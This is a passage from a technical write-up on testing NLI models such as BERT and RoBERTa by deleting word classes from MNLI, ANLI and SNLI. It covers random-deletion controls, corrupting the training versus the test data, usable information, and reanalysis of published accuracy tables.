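Negation is both an artefact and a carrier of meaning. It is spread over at least five classes:

| Word | Class under the Penn rules |
|---|---|
| not, n't, never | Adverb |
| no, in "no solution" | Determiner |
| no, in "no longer" | Adverb |
| nothing, none, no-one | Noun |
| nor | Conjunction |
| without | Preposition |

Santorini doesn't mention "nobody", but it should be a noun like "no-one". "No" as an answer to a question is an interjection, and none of the twelve classes is specifically for interjections.

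Removing any one word class deletes only some of the four negative words typical of contradictions. Removing nouns deletes "nobody" and "nothing", removing determiners deletes most uses of "no", and removing adverbs deletes "never". Each corruption therefore leaves part of the artefact for a model to use. Each also changes the meaning of only some negative sentences.

This makes a fall in accuracy after removing adverbs hard to interpret. The model may have lost a cue for contradiction, a word that reversed the meaning, or ordinary adverbs such as "quickly". Two runs would help, one that deletes only "not", "n't" and "never" and one that deletes all the other adverbs. Negation could also be deleted using a list of words from any class. Sugawara and colleagues did something similar for reading tests with a list of 15 logical words. It includes "no", "nor" and "not", but a version for NLI would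 also need "never", "nothing" and "nobody".

The choice of tagset also affects which words are removed. Universal Dependencies, a later annotation scheme, counts "not" as a particle and puts modals and auxiliaries in a class separate from other verbs. If someone repeated the experiment with a tagger that follows this scheme, removing adverbs would leave "not" in the sentences, and removing verbs would leave "is" and "can". The corruptions would therefore differ from Talman and colleagues' despite having the same names.

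### Deleting a word or marking the gap

An experimenter can replace a word instead of deleting it. Replacements differ in how much they reveal about the original word. In the examples, □ stands for a special token.

| Method | Premise without nouns | What the model can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The has not moved the two empty, and can find her. | The remaining words and their order |
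| Unknown-word or mask token | The □ has not moved the two empty □, and □ can find her. | Also the original length, and where each missing word stood |
| Class label | The NOUN has not moved the two empty NOUN, and NOUN can find her. | Also the class of each missing word |
| Numbered class label | The NOUN1 has not moved the two empty NOUN2, and NOUN3 can find her. | Also which missing words are the same |

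Padding is filler that a program normally tells the model to ignore. If padding replaces each removed word, the remaining words keep their original position numbers, so a model can still detect where words are missing. Putting all the padding at the end gives the same result as deleting the words.

Sugawara and colleagues replaced deleted words with the unknown-word token because the answer to many of their questions was a stretch of the passage, and deletion would have shifted its position. NLI has no answer spans to keep in place. Using the token would also preserve sentence length, a cue in SNLI. Deletion disturbs that cue but doesn't remove it, since long sentences tend to stay longer than short ones.

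Numbered labels preserve the most information. In the example, the hypothesis would become "She quickly moved both NOUN2", which shows that the two sentences mention the same thing. Sugawara and colleagues replaced the words of SQuAD, a reading test, with labels of this kind and trained BERT-large on the result. It scored 61.2, compared with 91.5 on the original text, on a measure of the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Matching up repeated labels was enough to answer many of the questions.

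A further drawback of mask tokens is that BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict masked words, so they may recover some of what was removed. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, masked the first noun in sentences from a paraphrase dataset. RoBERTa predicted the missing noun 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were also removed. They did not test whether it could restore a noun that had been deleted without leaving a mask.

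The unknown-word token avoids that association, but it rarely appears in BERT's input because the tokeniser breaks unfamiliar words into known pieces. Deletion also produces unfamiliar input, such as "the two empty, and can". No method avoids distribution shift, so it is worth running both deletion and masking. Much higher accuracy with masking would suggest that the model benefits from information about sentence length or the position of the gaps.

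### Tagging errors and empty sentences

Taggers are accurate on the kind of text they were trained on. Petrov and colleagues trained one on the Penn Treebank with the 45 Penn tags, and after they converted its output to the twelve classes, 97.7% of English words were in the right class. Training it directly on the twelve classes gave 96.8%, so the detailed tags are worth using even if the experiment needs only the broad ones.

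An MNLI pair has about 32 tokens on average. If 2.3% of tags are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, about half the pairs would contain at least one wrong tag. The true share may be higher, since MNLI includes telephone calls and fiction as well as edited prose.

Words that can be either nouns or verbs are a particular risk for this test. *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* reports that a simple neural tagger tagged 97.0% of such words correctly in Wall Street Journal text but only 77.6% in a collection of harder examples. When nouns are being removed, a tagging error can leave a noun in place or delete a verb. The error is worst when a word occurs in both sentences of a pair but is tagged differently in each, because deleting it from only one creates a mismatch that wasn't in the original. Checking about a hundred sentences by hand would show what share of the deleted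 words belonged to the class and what share of the class the tagger missed.

Some sentences lose all their words. Keeping only nouns and verbs leaves nothing of "Not really", and removing adjectives reduces "Incredible!" to an exclamation mark. If the premise is empty, the model has only the hypothesis to work with, like a hypothesis-only baseline. Talman and colleagues' token counts do not show how often this happened.

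Empty sentences should normally stay in the data, because dropping them could change the balance of labels and would mean that the corrupted and intact sets no longer contain the same pairs. The results should include the number of empty premises and hypotheses, and the accuracy on the remaining pairs. A program that skips blank lines can attach every later label to the wrong pair.

### Counting the deleted words

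Accuracy may fall simply because a lot of text is missing. The MNLI evaluation set has about 10,000 pairs, and removing nouns deletes roughly eight words per pair, while removing adverbs deletes fewer than two. The set contains only 4,233 numerals, so removing them leaves at least 57% of the pairs unchanged. Accuracy could then fall only slightly overall even if it fell a lot on the pairs that changed.

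A study should report the share of pairs affected as well as the number of words deleted. Sugawara and colleagues give both. In one test, they replaced numbers with random ones, and the score on the SWAG dataset hardly changed. Only 8% of its items contained a number, so the result is almost no evidence about whether models need numbers to solve the items that have them.

Removing nouns deletes about 28 words per pair in ANLI's first round, more than three times as many as in MNLI. This is partly because ANLI's premises are longer, but nouns also make up 52% of its words in the eight removable classes, compared with 33% in MNLI. Because ANLI loses more text, its accuracy could fall further even if the two datasets had equally strong artefacts.

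Talman and colleagues considered whether the number of deleted words explained their results. They point out that removing adverbs from the training data lowered accuracy more than removing determiners, which are far more common. The counts they quote, 492,895 adverbs and 886,966 determiners, cover only the premises. Including the hypotheses gives 730,145 and 1,370,204, so determiners are still far more common. The number of deleted words clearly doesn't fully explain the falls in accuracy, but comparing classes can't show how much of each fall it accounts for.

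### A random-deletion control

A better comparison is to delete the same number of words at random:

1. Count how many words the class deletion removes from a sentence. Call this k.
2. Go back to the intact sentence and delete k words at random, leaving the punctuation alone.
3. Do this separately for the premise and the hypothesis, and keep the gold label.
4. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds, and report the average accuracy and its spread.
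5. Corrupt the same split of the data, training or test, as in the class deletion.

Matching each sentence separately is important because premises and hypotheses lose different numbers of words. In the MNLI evaluation set, removing nouns deletes 54,700 words from the premises and 27,182 from the hypotheses. A control that matched only the total could remove too many words from either the premises or the hypotheses.

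Random deletion will remove some nouns too. If k of a sentence's n words are nouns, each word has a k/n chance of deletion, so

expected number of nouns deleted = k × k/n = k²/n

The premise about the wheelchairs has 14 words, three of which are nouns. The control, which deletes three words at random, would remove an average of 0.64 nouns and 2.36 other words. Deleting only non-nouns would give a sharper contrast, but that is impossible when more than half of a sentence's words are nouns.

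The effect of the class itself is then

class effect = accuracy after random deletion − accuracy after class deletion

In the invented example from the previous section, removing nouns lowered accuracy from 80% to 61.3%, a drop of 18.7 points. If deleting the same number of words at random lowered it to 65%, 15 of those points would be due to losing that many words of any kind, and only 3.7 to the words being nouns. If random deletion lowered accuracy only to 76%, 14.7 points would be due to the words being nouns.

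Talman and colleagues did not run a random-deletion control in either study, so it is a recommendation for future experiments. In 2022, they explained that they removed whole classes "instead of random words" to see how important each class was. Random deletion would have given them a baseline for judging that importance. An effect near zero relative to this baseline would mean that the class mattered about as much as an average selection of words. A negative effect would mean that it mattered less, as one might expect for determiners.

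## Choosing whether to corrupt the training data, the test data or both

Researchers can replace the training pairs, the test pairs or both with corrupted copies. Talman and colleagues tried all three settings, and each measures something different.

| Setting | Training pairs | Test pairs | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt-test | Intact | Corrupted | How well an ordinary model does without the deleted words |
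| Corrupt-both | Corrupted | Corrupted | How much a model can learn from the damaged text |
| Corrupt-train | Corrupted | Intact | Whether lessons from damaged text work on intact text |

### Corrupt-test and distribution shift

When a model trained on intact sentences mislabels a pair with the nouns removed, it may have needed information in the nouns, or the remaining words may have been enough but too unfamiliar for it to use. Accuracy on the corrupted test set therefore can't separate the effect of lost information from that of distribution shift.

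Researchers working on images had already run into this problem. They wanted to check feature-importance methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's decision. The usual check was to blank out the supposedly important pixels and see how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how misleading this can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value:

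| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 76.68% |
| Intact | Damaged | 0.5% |
| Damaged | Damaged | 63.53% |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 0.5% accuracy is close to guessing. But a model trained on damaged photographs recovered most of the accuracy from the remaining tenth of the pixels, so the 0.5% figure alone overstates how much a classifier needs the missing ones.

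Removing features can lower a model's accuracy even when those features carry no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 16 features that all shared a source of noise, only four of which were informative. A linear model fitted to all 16 can use the other 12 to cancel the noise in the informative four. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed uninformative features without refitting the model, but when they refitted it, accuracy held until they began to remove informative features. Determiners might play a similar part in NLI if a model uses them to work out a sentence's structure, even where the label doesn't depend on them.

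Remove-and-retrain applies the same kind of removal to the training and test data, then trains new models on the result. The study that introduced it trained five models for each condition and compared every method with random removal.

High accuracy in corrupt-test is still good evidence, but low accuracy is ambiguous. Corrupt-test is also the right setting for a claim about models trained in the usual way, because the other two settings train the model on corrupted data.

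### What corrupt-both adds

In corrupt-both, the model gets used to missing words during training, so less of the fall in accuracy comes from distribution shift. Take the earlier invented example, in which removing nouns lowers accuracy from 80% to 61.3%, and suppose that the model scores 68% in corrupt-both. The fall then has two parts:

80 − 61.3 = (80 − 68) + (68 − 61.3) = 12 + 6.7

Retraining recovers 6.7 points and leaves a loss of 12.

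On MNLI, all 14 corruptions reduced accuracy less when applied to both the training and test data than when applied to the test data alone. Talman and colleagues suggest that the model relies on artefacts even more when both are corrupted. A simpler explanation is that training on corrupted data reduced the distribution shift between training and test. Either or both could be true, and comparing the two accuracies isn't enough to tell which.

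The recovered points may come partly from cues that an ordinary model never uses, such as the stray "ca" left when "can't" loses its negation. Only a model retrained on the corrupted text can learn to connect "ca" with contradiction. High accuracy in corrupt-both therefore shows that the damaged text contains learnable clues to the label, but not that models trained on the original dataset depend on those clues or that the clues are artefacts.

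Low accuracy in corrupt-both is better evidence that the deleted words mattered than low accuracy in corrupt-test. This evidence applies only to the type of model and the amount of training data in the experiment. Some mismatch also remains because BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained on intact English. Hooker and colleagues avoided this by training every model from random initial values, but an NLI model trained that way would lose the benefits of pre-training.

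### What corrupt-train can and cannot show

Corrupt-train removes words only from the training data, so a high score cannot show that the test set is solvable without those words. The model may have learned roughly what the three labels mean from the corrupted pairs, then applied its knowledge of English to the complete test sentences. It may also have learned artefacts that survive the deletion, such as the link between "never" and contradiction when nouns are removed.

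Corrupting only the training data can show how much the deleted words contribute to teaching the task. The result needs a comparison, because a pre-trained model might not need much teaching. If a small sample of intact pairs produced the same accuracy as the whole corrupted training set, a high score would be weak evidence about artefacts. A low score is also ambiguous, because the intact test sentences differ from the corrupted ones used in training.

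### Usable information

Information theory can state more exactly what corrupt-both measures. Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing an input X reduces uncertainty about a label Y. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with this assumption. Encrypting a message makes its label far harder to predict but doesn't change the mutual information between them.

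They replace the unlimited observer with a family of models, V. For NLI, V might be every model that fine-tuning BERT could produce. The definition compares the best predictions with and without the input:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct label given input X, and ∅ is an empty input. E is the average over the data, and "inf" is the lowest value that models in the family can reach or approach. The difference, I_V, is the usable information in bits.

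If three labels are equally common, a model that sees no input does best by giving each a probability of one third, so H_V(Y) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the best model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every pair, H_V(Y|X) is 0.322 bits and the usable information is 1.263 bits. Usable information can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include models that ignore the input.

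Now let τ be a corruption. The usable information in the damaged text is

I_V(τ(X) → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|τ(X))

The last term depends on the best model for damaged input, and the way to find that model is to train on damaged input. A model f₀ trained on intact text also belongs to V, so it cannot beat the best one:

E[−log₂ f₀[τ(X)](Y)] ≥ H_V(Y|τ(X))

Corrupt-test uses f₀ anyway, so its result is only a lower bound on the usable information, while corrupt-both estimates the quantity itself. A failure in corrupt-test is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because the usable information may be well above the bound.

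### Why accuracy can rise after deletion

If a corruption τ is a fixed rule applied only to the input, it cannot increase Shannon information about the label, because the data processing inequality gives I(τ(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). It can increase the information that a particular model is able to use. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents available to a model that could not have decrypted it.

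*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a family containing only linear models. Even if an input determines the label through a complicated non-linear pattern, a linear model can use little of that information to predict the label.

Deleting words can help a limited model. If a model reads only the first 50 words of a premise, removing the determiners could bring a decisive word at position 53 into range. A model that can read the full premise and ignore determiners gains nothing in principle, but with limited training data it may still do better without them because it has fewer accidental patterns to learn. An improvement after deletion is therefore not necessarily due to a mistake in the code. Talman and colleagues saw small improvements on two of ANLI's three rounds, although they had not retrained the model for those tests.

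### How much information survives in SNLI

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turn the definition of V-usable information into a practical procedure. They fine-tune one model on the input and another on empty strings, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels of held-out pairs. When they change the input, they fine-tune a model on the changed version.

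These are their results for BERT-base on SNLI, in bits. The averages weight the three labels equally, which roughly matches the labels' frequencies in the dataset.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 |
| Shuffled words | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
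| Words shared by both sentences | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 |

Shuffling the words leaves 94% of the usable information, so BERT can get most of what it uses in SNLI without word order. The hypothesis alone provides 48%, which confirms the earlier hypothesis-only results with a stronger model. The premise alone provides nothing, which makes sense because workers wrote one hypothesis of each label for every caption. This result is also a check on the method, since a clearly positive figure would have suggested an error. The small negative values are possible because the average usable information for one label can be negative, although the figure for the whole dataset cannot.

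Words shared by the premise and hypothesis are more useful for predicting entailment than for predicting the other labels. Removing nouns also removes many of these shared words, so it could lower accuracy on entailment examples in particular.

Usable information, measured in bits, is more sensitive than accuracy because it depends on the model's confidence. It is therefore also more affected by overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. By the tenth pass through SNLI, usable information was at its lowest for all four models that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten passes in each MNLI experiment. This may have reduced accuracy only slightly, but calculating usable information from models trained for that long would probably underestimate it.

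### Deleting word classes from a language model's context

The closest experiment to a word-class test with and without retraining comes from language modelling, where a model predicts the next word of a text. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) studied which parts of a long context help with this prediction. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia.

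Their basic comparison used three kinds of model. One received up to 512 tokens of ordinary context before the word it had to predict. Another received an additional 512 tokens of earlier text. The third also received the earlier text, but only after a corruption. If L is the average loss on held-out text, then

share of information removed = (L_corrupted − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

This share is 0 if the corrupted context is as useful as the full context and 1 if it is no better than having no extra context. One minus this share corresponds to the retained share, but uses loss instead of accuracy.

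For predictions in the first 256 tokens after the corrupted passage, keeping only its nouns removed 20% of the usable information. Keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words, meaning everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, removed much more. (The paper's abstract puts the loss from the noun-only version below 15%, which does not match the 20% in its results.)

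For predictions further away, deleting the function words gave better results than keeping the full context. O'Connor and Andreas found this improvement in repeated training runs and suspect that deletion reduced overfitting, since their model did noticeably better on its training text than on held-out text. They also argue that the improvement must result from estimating information on a finite sample, because usable information cannot be negative. But that rule applies to the total usable information in an input, which a deletion could still increase.

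They then repeated the test without retraining on corrupted text. They did train the model with some of the early context replaced by padding, so that padding, unlike the other corruptions, had appeared in training. Deleting word classes now did a lot of damage, even when the same deletion had removed no usable information in the retrained models. Shuffling words within groups of three did little damage by comparison. Retraining therefore changed the ranking of the corruptions as well as the size of their effects. An NLI study that ranks word classes by accuracy when only the test data is corrupted could get the order wrong for the same reason.

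The percentages don't apply to NLI, because the corrupted passage was distant context and the words just before the prediction were intact. O'Connor and Andreas warn that other tasks might give very different results.

### Objections to retraining

Retraining can hide the importance of a word if another word supplies the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." The sentiment is still obvious when "great" is masked. Their solution is to mask the most important words, retrain, recalculate which words are important, and repeat. The equivalent for word classes is to delete nouns, then nouns and verbs, and so on. If accuracy barely falls after each of the first two deletions but falls sharply after the third, the classes were substituting for one another.

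*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises three other objections to retraining: it takes a lot of computation, it can leak the correct label, and it evaluates a substitute for the original model. The label leaks when it influences which words are removed. As Madsen and colleagues explain, if a method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive. Deleting a word class avoids this because the tagger never receives the label. Using a substitute is a problem when explaining a particular classifier, but less so when judging a dataset, where the question is what a type of model can learn.

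Fine-tuning a separate model for each removed word class takes extra compute. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* and *F-Fidelity* (2024) both propose fine-tuning once on examples with random parts missing, so that damaged input is no longer unfamiliar. Talman and colleagues came close to this when they trained BERT on MNLI together with eight corrupted copies, each missing one class. Its accuracy on intact pairs rose slightly, from 83.7% to 84.1%. They did not report its accuracy on the corrupted test sets, which would have shown whether one model could replace eight. Random masking is a less exact match for the word-class test, because a sentence with a few random gaps differs from one with no nouns.

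More recently, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) questioned what a fall in accuracy after retraining proves. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, revised for a 2026 workshop, they blurred the importance maps that determine which pixels are removed. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, apparently because it makes the removed pixels form larger patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 71.0% after removing half the pixels at scattered points, but 28.2% after removing half in a single random rectangle.

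This is a serious problem for ranking explanation methods. It matters less for the corruption test, which is about the information in the data, but it affects the random-deletion control. Deleting the same number of words may do a different amount of damage if the gaps fall in a different pattern. A second control could delete one continuous run of words from each sentence. Song and colleagues tested only images and say the bias may take another form in text.

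Final accuracy can also hide how hard the damaged text is to learn from. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measure this by training on a growing part of the dataset and adding up the loss on each new block of labels before the model trains on it:

description length = sum over blocks of −log₂ p(labels in the block | inputs, earlier blocks)

If a model reaches the same final accuracy on intact and corrupted text but the corrupted version has a greater description length, the model needed more examples of the corrupted text to reach that accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the result depends on the order of the examples, which is why Perez and colleagues average over five random seeds. For a corruption study, a plot of accuracy against training-set size would show much the same thing.

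### A recommended order of runs

The three settings and the baseline need only two sets of models. Those trained on intact pairs provide the baseline and corrupt-test results, while those trained on corrupted pairs provide the corrupt-train and corrupt-both results.

1. Fix the corruption and the predicted fall before training anything. Set aside some training pairs for choosing the learning rate and number of passes. MNLI's public development set usually serves as the test set, so it should play no part in those choices.
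2. Train five models on intact pairs, each with a different random seed, and test them on intact pairs. If their accuracy is well below published scores for the same model, fix the training first.
3. Train a model on empty inputs. Its accuracy should be close to chance, and its loss gives H_V(Y).
4. Test the five intact models on the corrupted test set. If accuracy hardly falls, the remaining words are already known to be enough for most pairs, and retraining is less urgent.
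5. Train five models on corrupted pairs, with the same seeds and the same range of training settings. Choose the settings using corrupted pairs. Test the models on corrupted pairs for corrupt-both and on intact pairs for corrupt-train.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the random-deletion control, using a new random deletion for each seed.
7. Repeat corrupt-both with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 80% of SNLI gave the same estimate of usable information as all of it. If the estimate is still rising at full size, it is probably too low.
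8. Report the mean and spread over seeds for accuracy and usable information, with separate figures for each label.

For eight word classes, this requires five intact models, 40 corrupted ones and 40 controls, plus the model with empty inputs and those trained on the smaller training sets. Perez and colleagues save time by searching for good training settings with only the first seed and reusing them for the others.

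With five runs, a 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus about 1.24 standard deviations. This interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of test pairs, which adds a standard error of about 0.4 points at 80% accuracy on 10,000 pairs. Talman and colleagues report a single accuracy for each corruption and setting, with no measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point between word classes may be noise.

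## Reading the results on MNLI and ANLI

In work presented at the 2021 Nordic Conference on Computational Linguistics, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, and RoBERTa-large on a mixture of datasets that included ANLI. Without nouns, BERT kept most of its accuracy on MNLI, while RoBERTa lost most of its accuracy on ANLI. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better dataset. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages show how well fine-tuned models of that period could handle sentences with words removed. Reanalysis supports the MNLI figures well, but the comparison with ANLI is much less reliable.

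### BERT on 14 corrupted versions of MNLI

BERT labelled 83.74% of MNLI's matched development pairs correctly when no words were deleted, compared with one third expected by chance. The table gives its percentage accuracy after each corruption and, for the two settings that corrupt the test pairs, the share of accuracy retained.

| Version of MNLI | Corrupt-train | Corrupt-test | Corrupt-both | Retained share, corrupt-test | Retained share, corrupt-both |
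|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conjunctions | 83.09 | 82.75 | 83.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| No pronouns | 83.27 | 81.98 | 82.65 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| No numerals | 82.37 | 81.71 | 81.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| No determiners | 83.15 | 79.29 | 81.32 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| No adjectives | 81.67 | 74.61 | 76.44 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| No verbs | 81.40 | 73.96 | 76.30 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| No adverbs | 80.21 | 72.41 | 75.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
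| No nouns | 80.72 | 69.80 | 73.38 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| No nouns or pronouns | 79.74 | 68.41 | 72.14 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs | 79.81 | 71.81 | 76.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Only nouns, verbs, adverbs | 67.58 | 62.58 | 67.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives | 75.54 | 61.90 | 68.20 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Only nouns, verbs, pronouns | 72.55 | 54.59 | 62.18 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
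| Only nouns, verbs | 71.14 | 52.90 | 61.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

A BERT model trained on the original text keeps 72% of its above-chance accuracy when tested on sentences without nouns, or (69.80 − 33.33) / (83.74 − 33.33). Training on noun-free text raises this to 79%. Some noun-free pairs, such as the one with "not all" and "every single", still allow inference, but such pairs seem unlikely to account for the full 72%.

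The version that keeps only nouns and verbs gives 52.90%. Adding adverbs gains 9.68 points, adding adjectives gains 9.00, and adding both gains 18.91, almost exactly the sum of the two. If adverbs and adjectives often carried the same information, adding both would have gained less. Pronouns add only 1.69 points, although MNLI has more pronouns than adverbs.

BERT also did slightly better with only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs (71.81%) than with everything except the nouns (69.80%), even though removing all the other words took out more tokens than removing the nouns (142,135 versus 81,882).

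One row seems to contain a copying error. The version with only nouns, verbs and adverbs has 67.58% in both corrupt-train and corrupt-both. That is plausible for corrupt-both, where the version with adjectives instead of adverbs scores 68.20%. In corrupt-train, it would mean that adding adverbs to nouns and verbs lowered accuracy from 71.14% to 67.58%, whereas adding adjectives raised it to 75.54%. Corrupt-train is also between 3.5 and 10.4 points higher than corrupt-both in the other four keep-only rows. The true corrupt-train figure is probably in the seventies, but it's safest to treat it as missing.

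### Variation between training runs

Removing any one word class from only the training data lowered BERT's score by at most 3.53 points. Talman and colleagues point out that removing adverbs had the largest effect, although the training data contain 4.5 times as many nouns. But removing nouns lowered the score by 3.02 points, and a half-point difference is too small to rank the two classes when each was tested in only one run.

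In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the 9,815 matched development pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

The same 100 models varied widely in accuracy on HANS, a set of pairs designed to detect reliance on shallow matching. One type of pair swaps the subject and object, so the doctor visits the lawyer in the premise and the lawyer visits the doctor in the hypothesis. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Corrupted sentences, like HANS pairs, are unlike the training data, so corrupt-test scores may also vary more between runs than ordinary MNLI scores do. HANS is an extreme case, because its hardest pairs contradict a shortcut that MNLI encourages. Still, verbs, adjectives and adverbs might rank differently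 in a second run, because their corrupt-test scores are only 2.2 points apart.

Run-to-run variation also matters for the model that Talman and colleagues trained on intact MNLI plus eight corrupted copies, to find out whether the mixture would confuse it. Its accuracy on intact pairs went up slightly instead, from 83.74% to 84.09% on the matched set and from 83.76% to 84.30% on the mismatched set. (They give the mismatched gain as 0.56 points, which is the difference from the matched baseline. The correct figure is 0.54.)

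Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for checking a difference like this. For an accuracy p on n items, and for the difference between two accuracies A and B,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Each of the two matched accuracies has a standard error of 0.37 points, so their difference has a standard error of 0.52 points. The gain of 0.35 points is smaller than that.

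This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Miller recommends a paired comparison when both have answered the same ones, because models tend to find the same items hard. That requires the answer to each item, which the paper does not give, but McCoy and colleagues supply a rough substitute. Two of their BERT models agreed, on average, on 93.1% of labels, so at most 6.9% of pairs could be right for one model and wrong for the other. If the same rate applies here, the paired standard error is at most

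√(0.069 / 9,815) = 0.27 points

and a difference of more than 1.96 times this, or 0.52 points, is significant at the usual 5% level. The matched gain falls short and the mismatched gain just passes. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which could easily produce half a point. The starting figure of 83.74% is also near the bottom of the range that McCoy and colleagues found, so a second run on intact data would probably have scored a little higher anyway.

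Talman and colleagues suggest that the missing words acted as regularisation, making BERT less likely to learn accidental patterns. That is possible, but the model also trained on nine versions of every pair, so a fair test would give the ordinary model the same number of training steps. It is safer to conclude that adding eight sets of sentences with missing words did no visible harm.

### The cost of each deleted word

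MNLI's matched development set contains nearly five times as many nouns as adverbs, so the total falls in accuracy don't show which words matter most individually. A rough measure is the net number of correct answers lost for every 100 words deleted:

lost answers per 100 words = 100 × (fall in accuracy × number of pairs) / words deleted

Removing adverbs from the test pairs lowers accuracy by 11.33 points, which is 1,112 fewer correct answers on the 9,815 pairs. It deletes 17,639 words, so there are 6.3 fewer correct answers for every 100 adverbs removed.

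| Deleted class | Words per pair | Fall in corrupt-test (points) | Answers lost per 100 words, corrupt-test | Answers lost per 100 words, corrupt-both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 1.8 | 11.33 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerals | 0.4 | 2.03 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Adjectives | 2.4 | 9.13 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Nouns | 8.3 | 13.94 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Verbs | 5.9 | 9.78 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Determiners | 3.4 | 4.45 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
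| Conjunctions | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Pronouns | 2.1 | 1.76 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Removing one adverb lowers accuracy nearly four times as much as removing one noun and nearly five times as much as removing one determiner. Numerals have the next largest effect per word, and after retraining their effect is almost equal to that of adverbs. Talman and colleagues describe the effect of removing numerals as small, but the total effect is small only because MNLI has so few of them.

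The comparison with nouns is somewhat unfair. BERT can get each pair wrong only once, so if deleting one noun is enough to cause an error, deleting seven more raises the number of deleted words but not the number of errors. Classes with many words per pair will therefore seem to matter less per word. Pronouns are a better comparison because they are about as common as adverbs. Deleting 20,526 pronouns lowered accuracy by 1.76 points, while deleting 17,639 adverbs lowered it by 11.33.

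#### Could negation explain the adverb result?

The adverbs include "not", "n't" and "never", so an obvious explanation is that removing adverbs also removed the negations from BERT's input. Talman and colleagues did not test this, but other people's counts allow a rough estimate.

According to the MNLI paper, 31% of the development pairs contain a negation. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 MNLI pairs containing negation and judged that dropping it would change the correct label in 48. This suggests that about 15% of all pairs depend on a negation. BERT labels about 84% of intact pairs correctly, so around 12.5% of all pairs could go from right to wrong. Hossain and colleagues also found that 84% of the negations were particles such as "not", "n't" and "no". Counting only these lowers the estimate to 10.5%.

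This estimate is close to the 11.33 points that BERT lost, but it is probably too high because it includes the determiner "no", which remains when the adverbs are removed. The 48% also comes from a small sample and has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The loss of negation could well explain a large part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

The ANLI results weakly suggest that adverbs other than negations matter too. In the first round, deleting adverbs lost 5.7 correct answers per 100 words removed, again more than deleting any other class. Yet Nie and colleagues found negation in only 2% of that round's premises and 6% of its hypotheses, compared with 14% and 16% in matched MNLI. The 5.7 figure is imprecise, however, because it comes from 1,000 test pairs.

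If the loss of negation explains the drop in accuracy, the drop should occur mainly on contradictions. Hossain and colleagues judged that the negation mattered in 76% of the contradictions in their sample, but in only 22% of the entailments and 17% of the neutral pairs. Accuracy for each label would therefore be informative, but it would not show whether removing negation changed the meaning or just removed a statistical cue, because the negative words that Gururangan and colleagues identified as artefacts are also associated with contradiction.

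Contradictions that contain an irrelevant negation could distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy fell on those pairs as well, BERT had probably been using the negation as a cue, because the correct label doesn't depend on it.

### RoBERTa on ANLI

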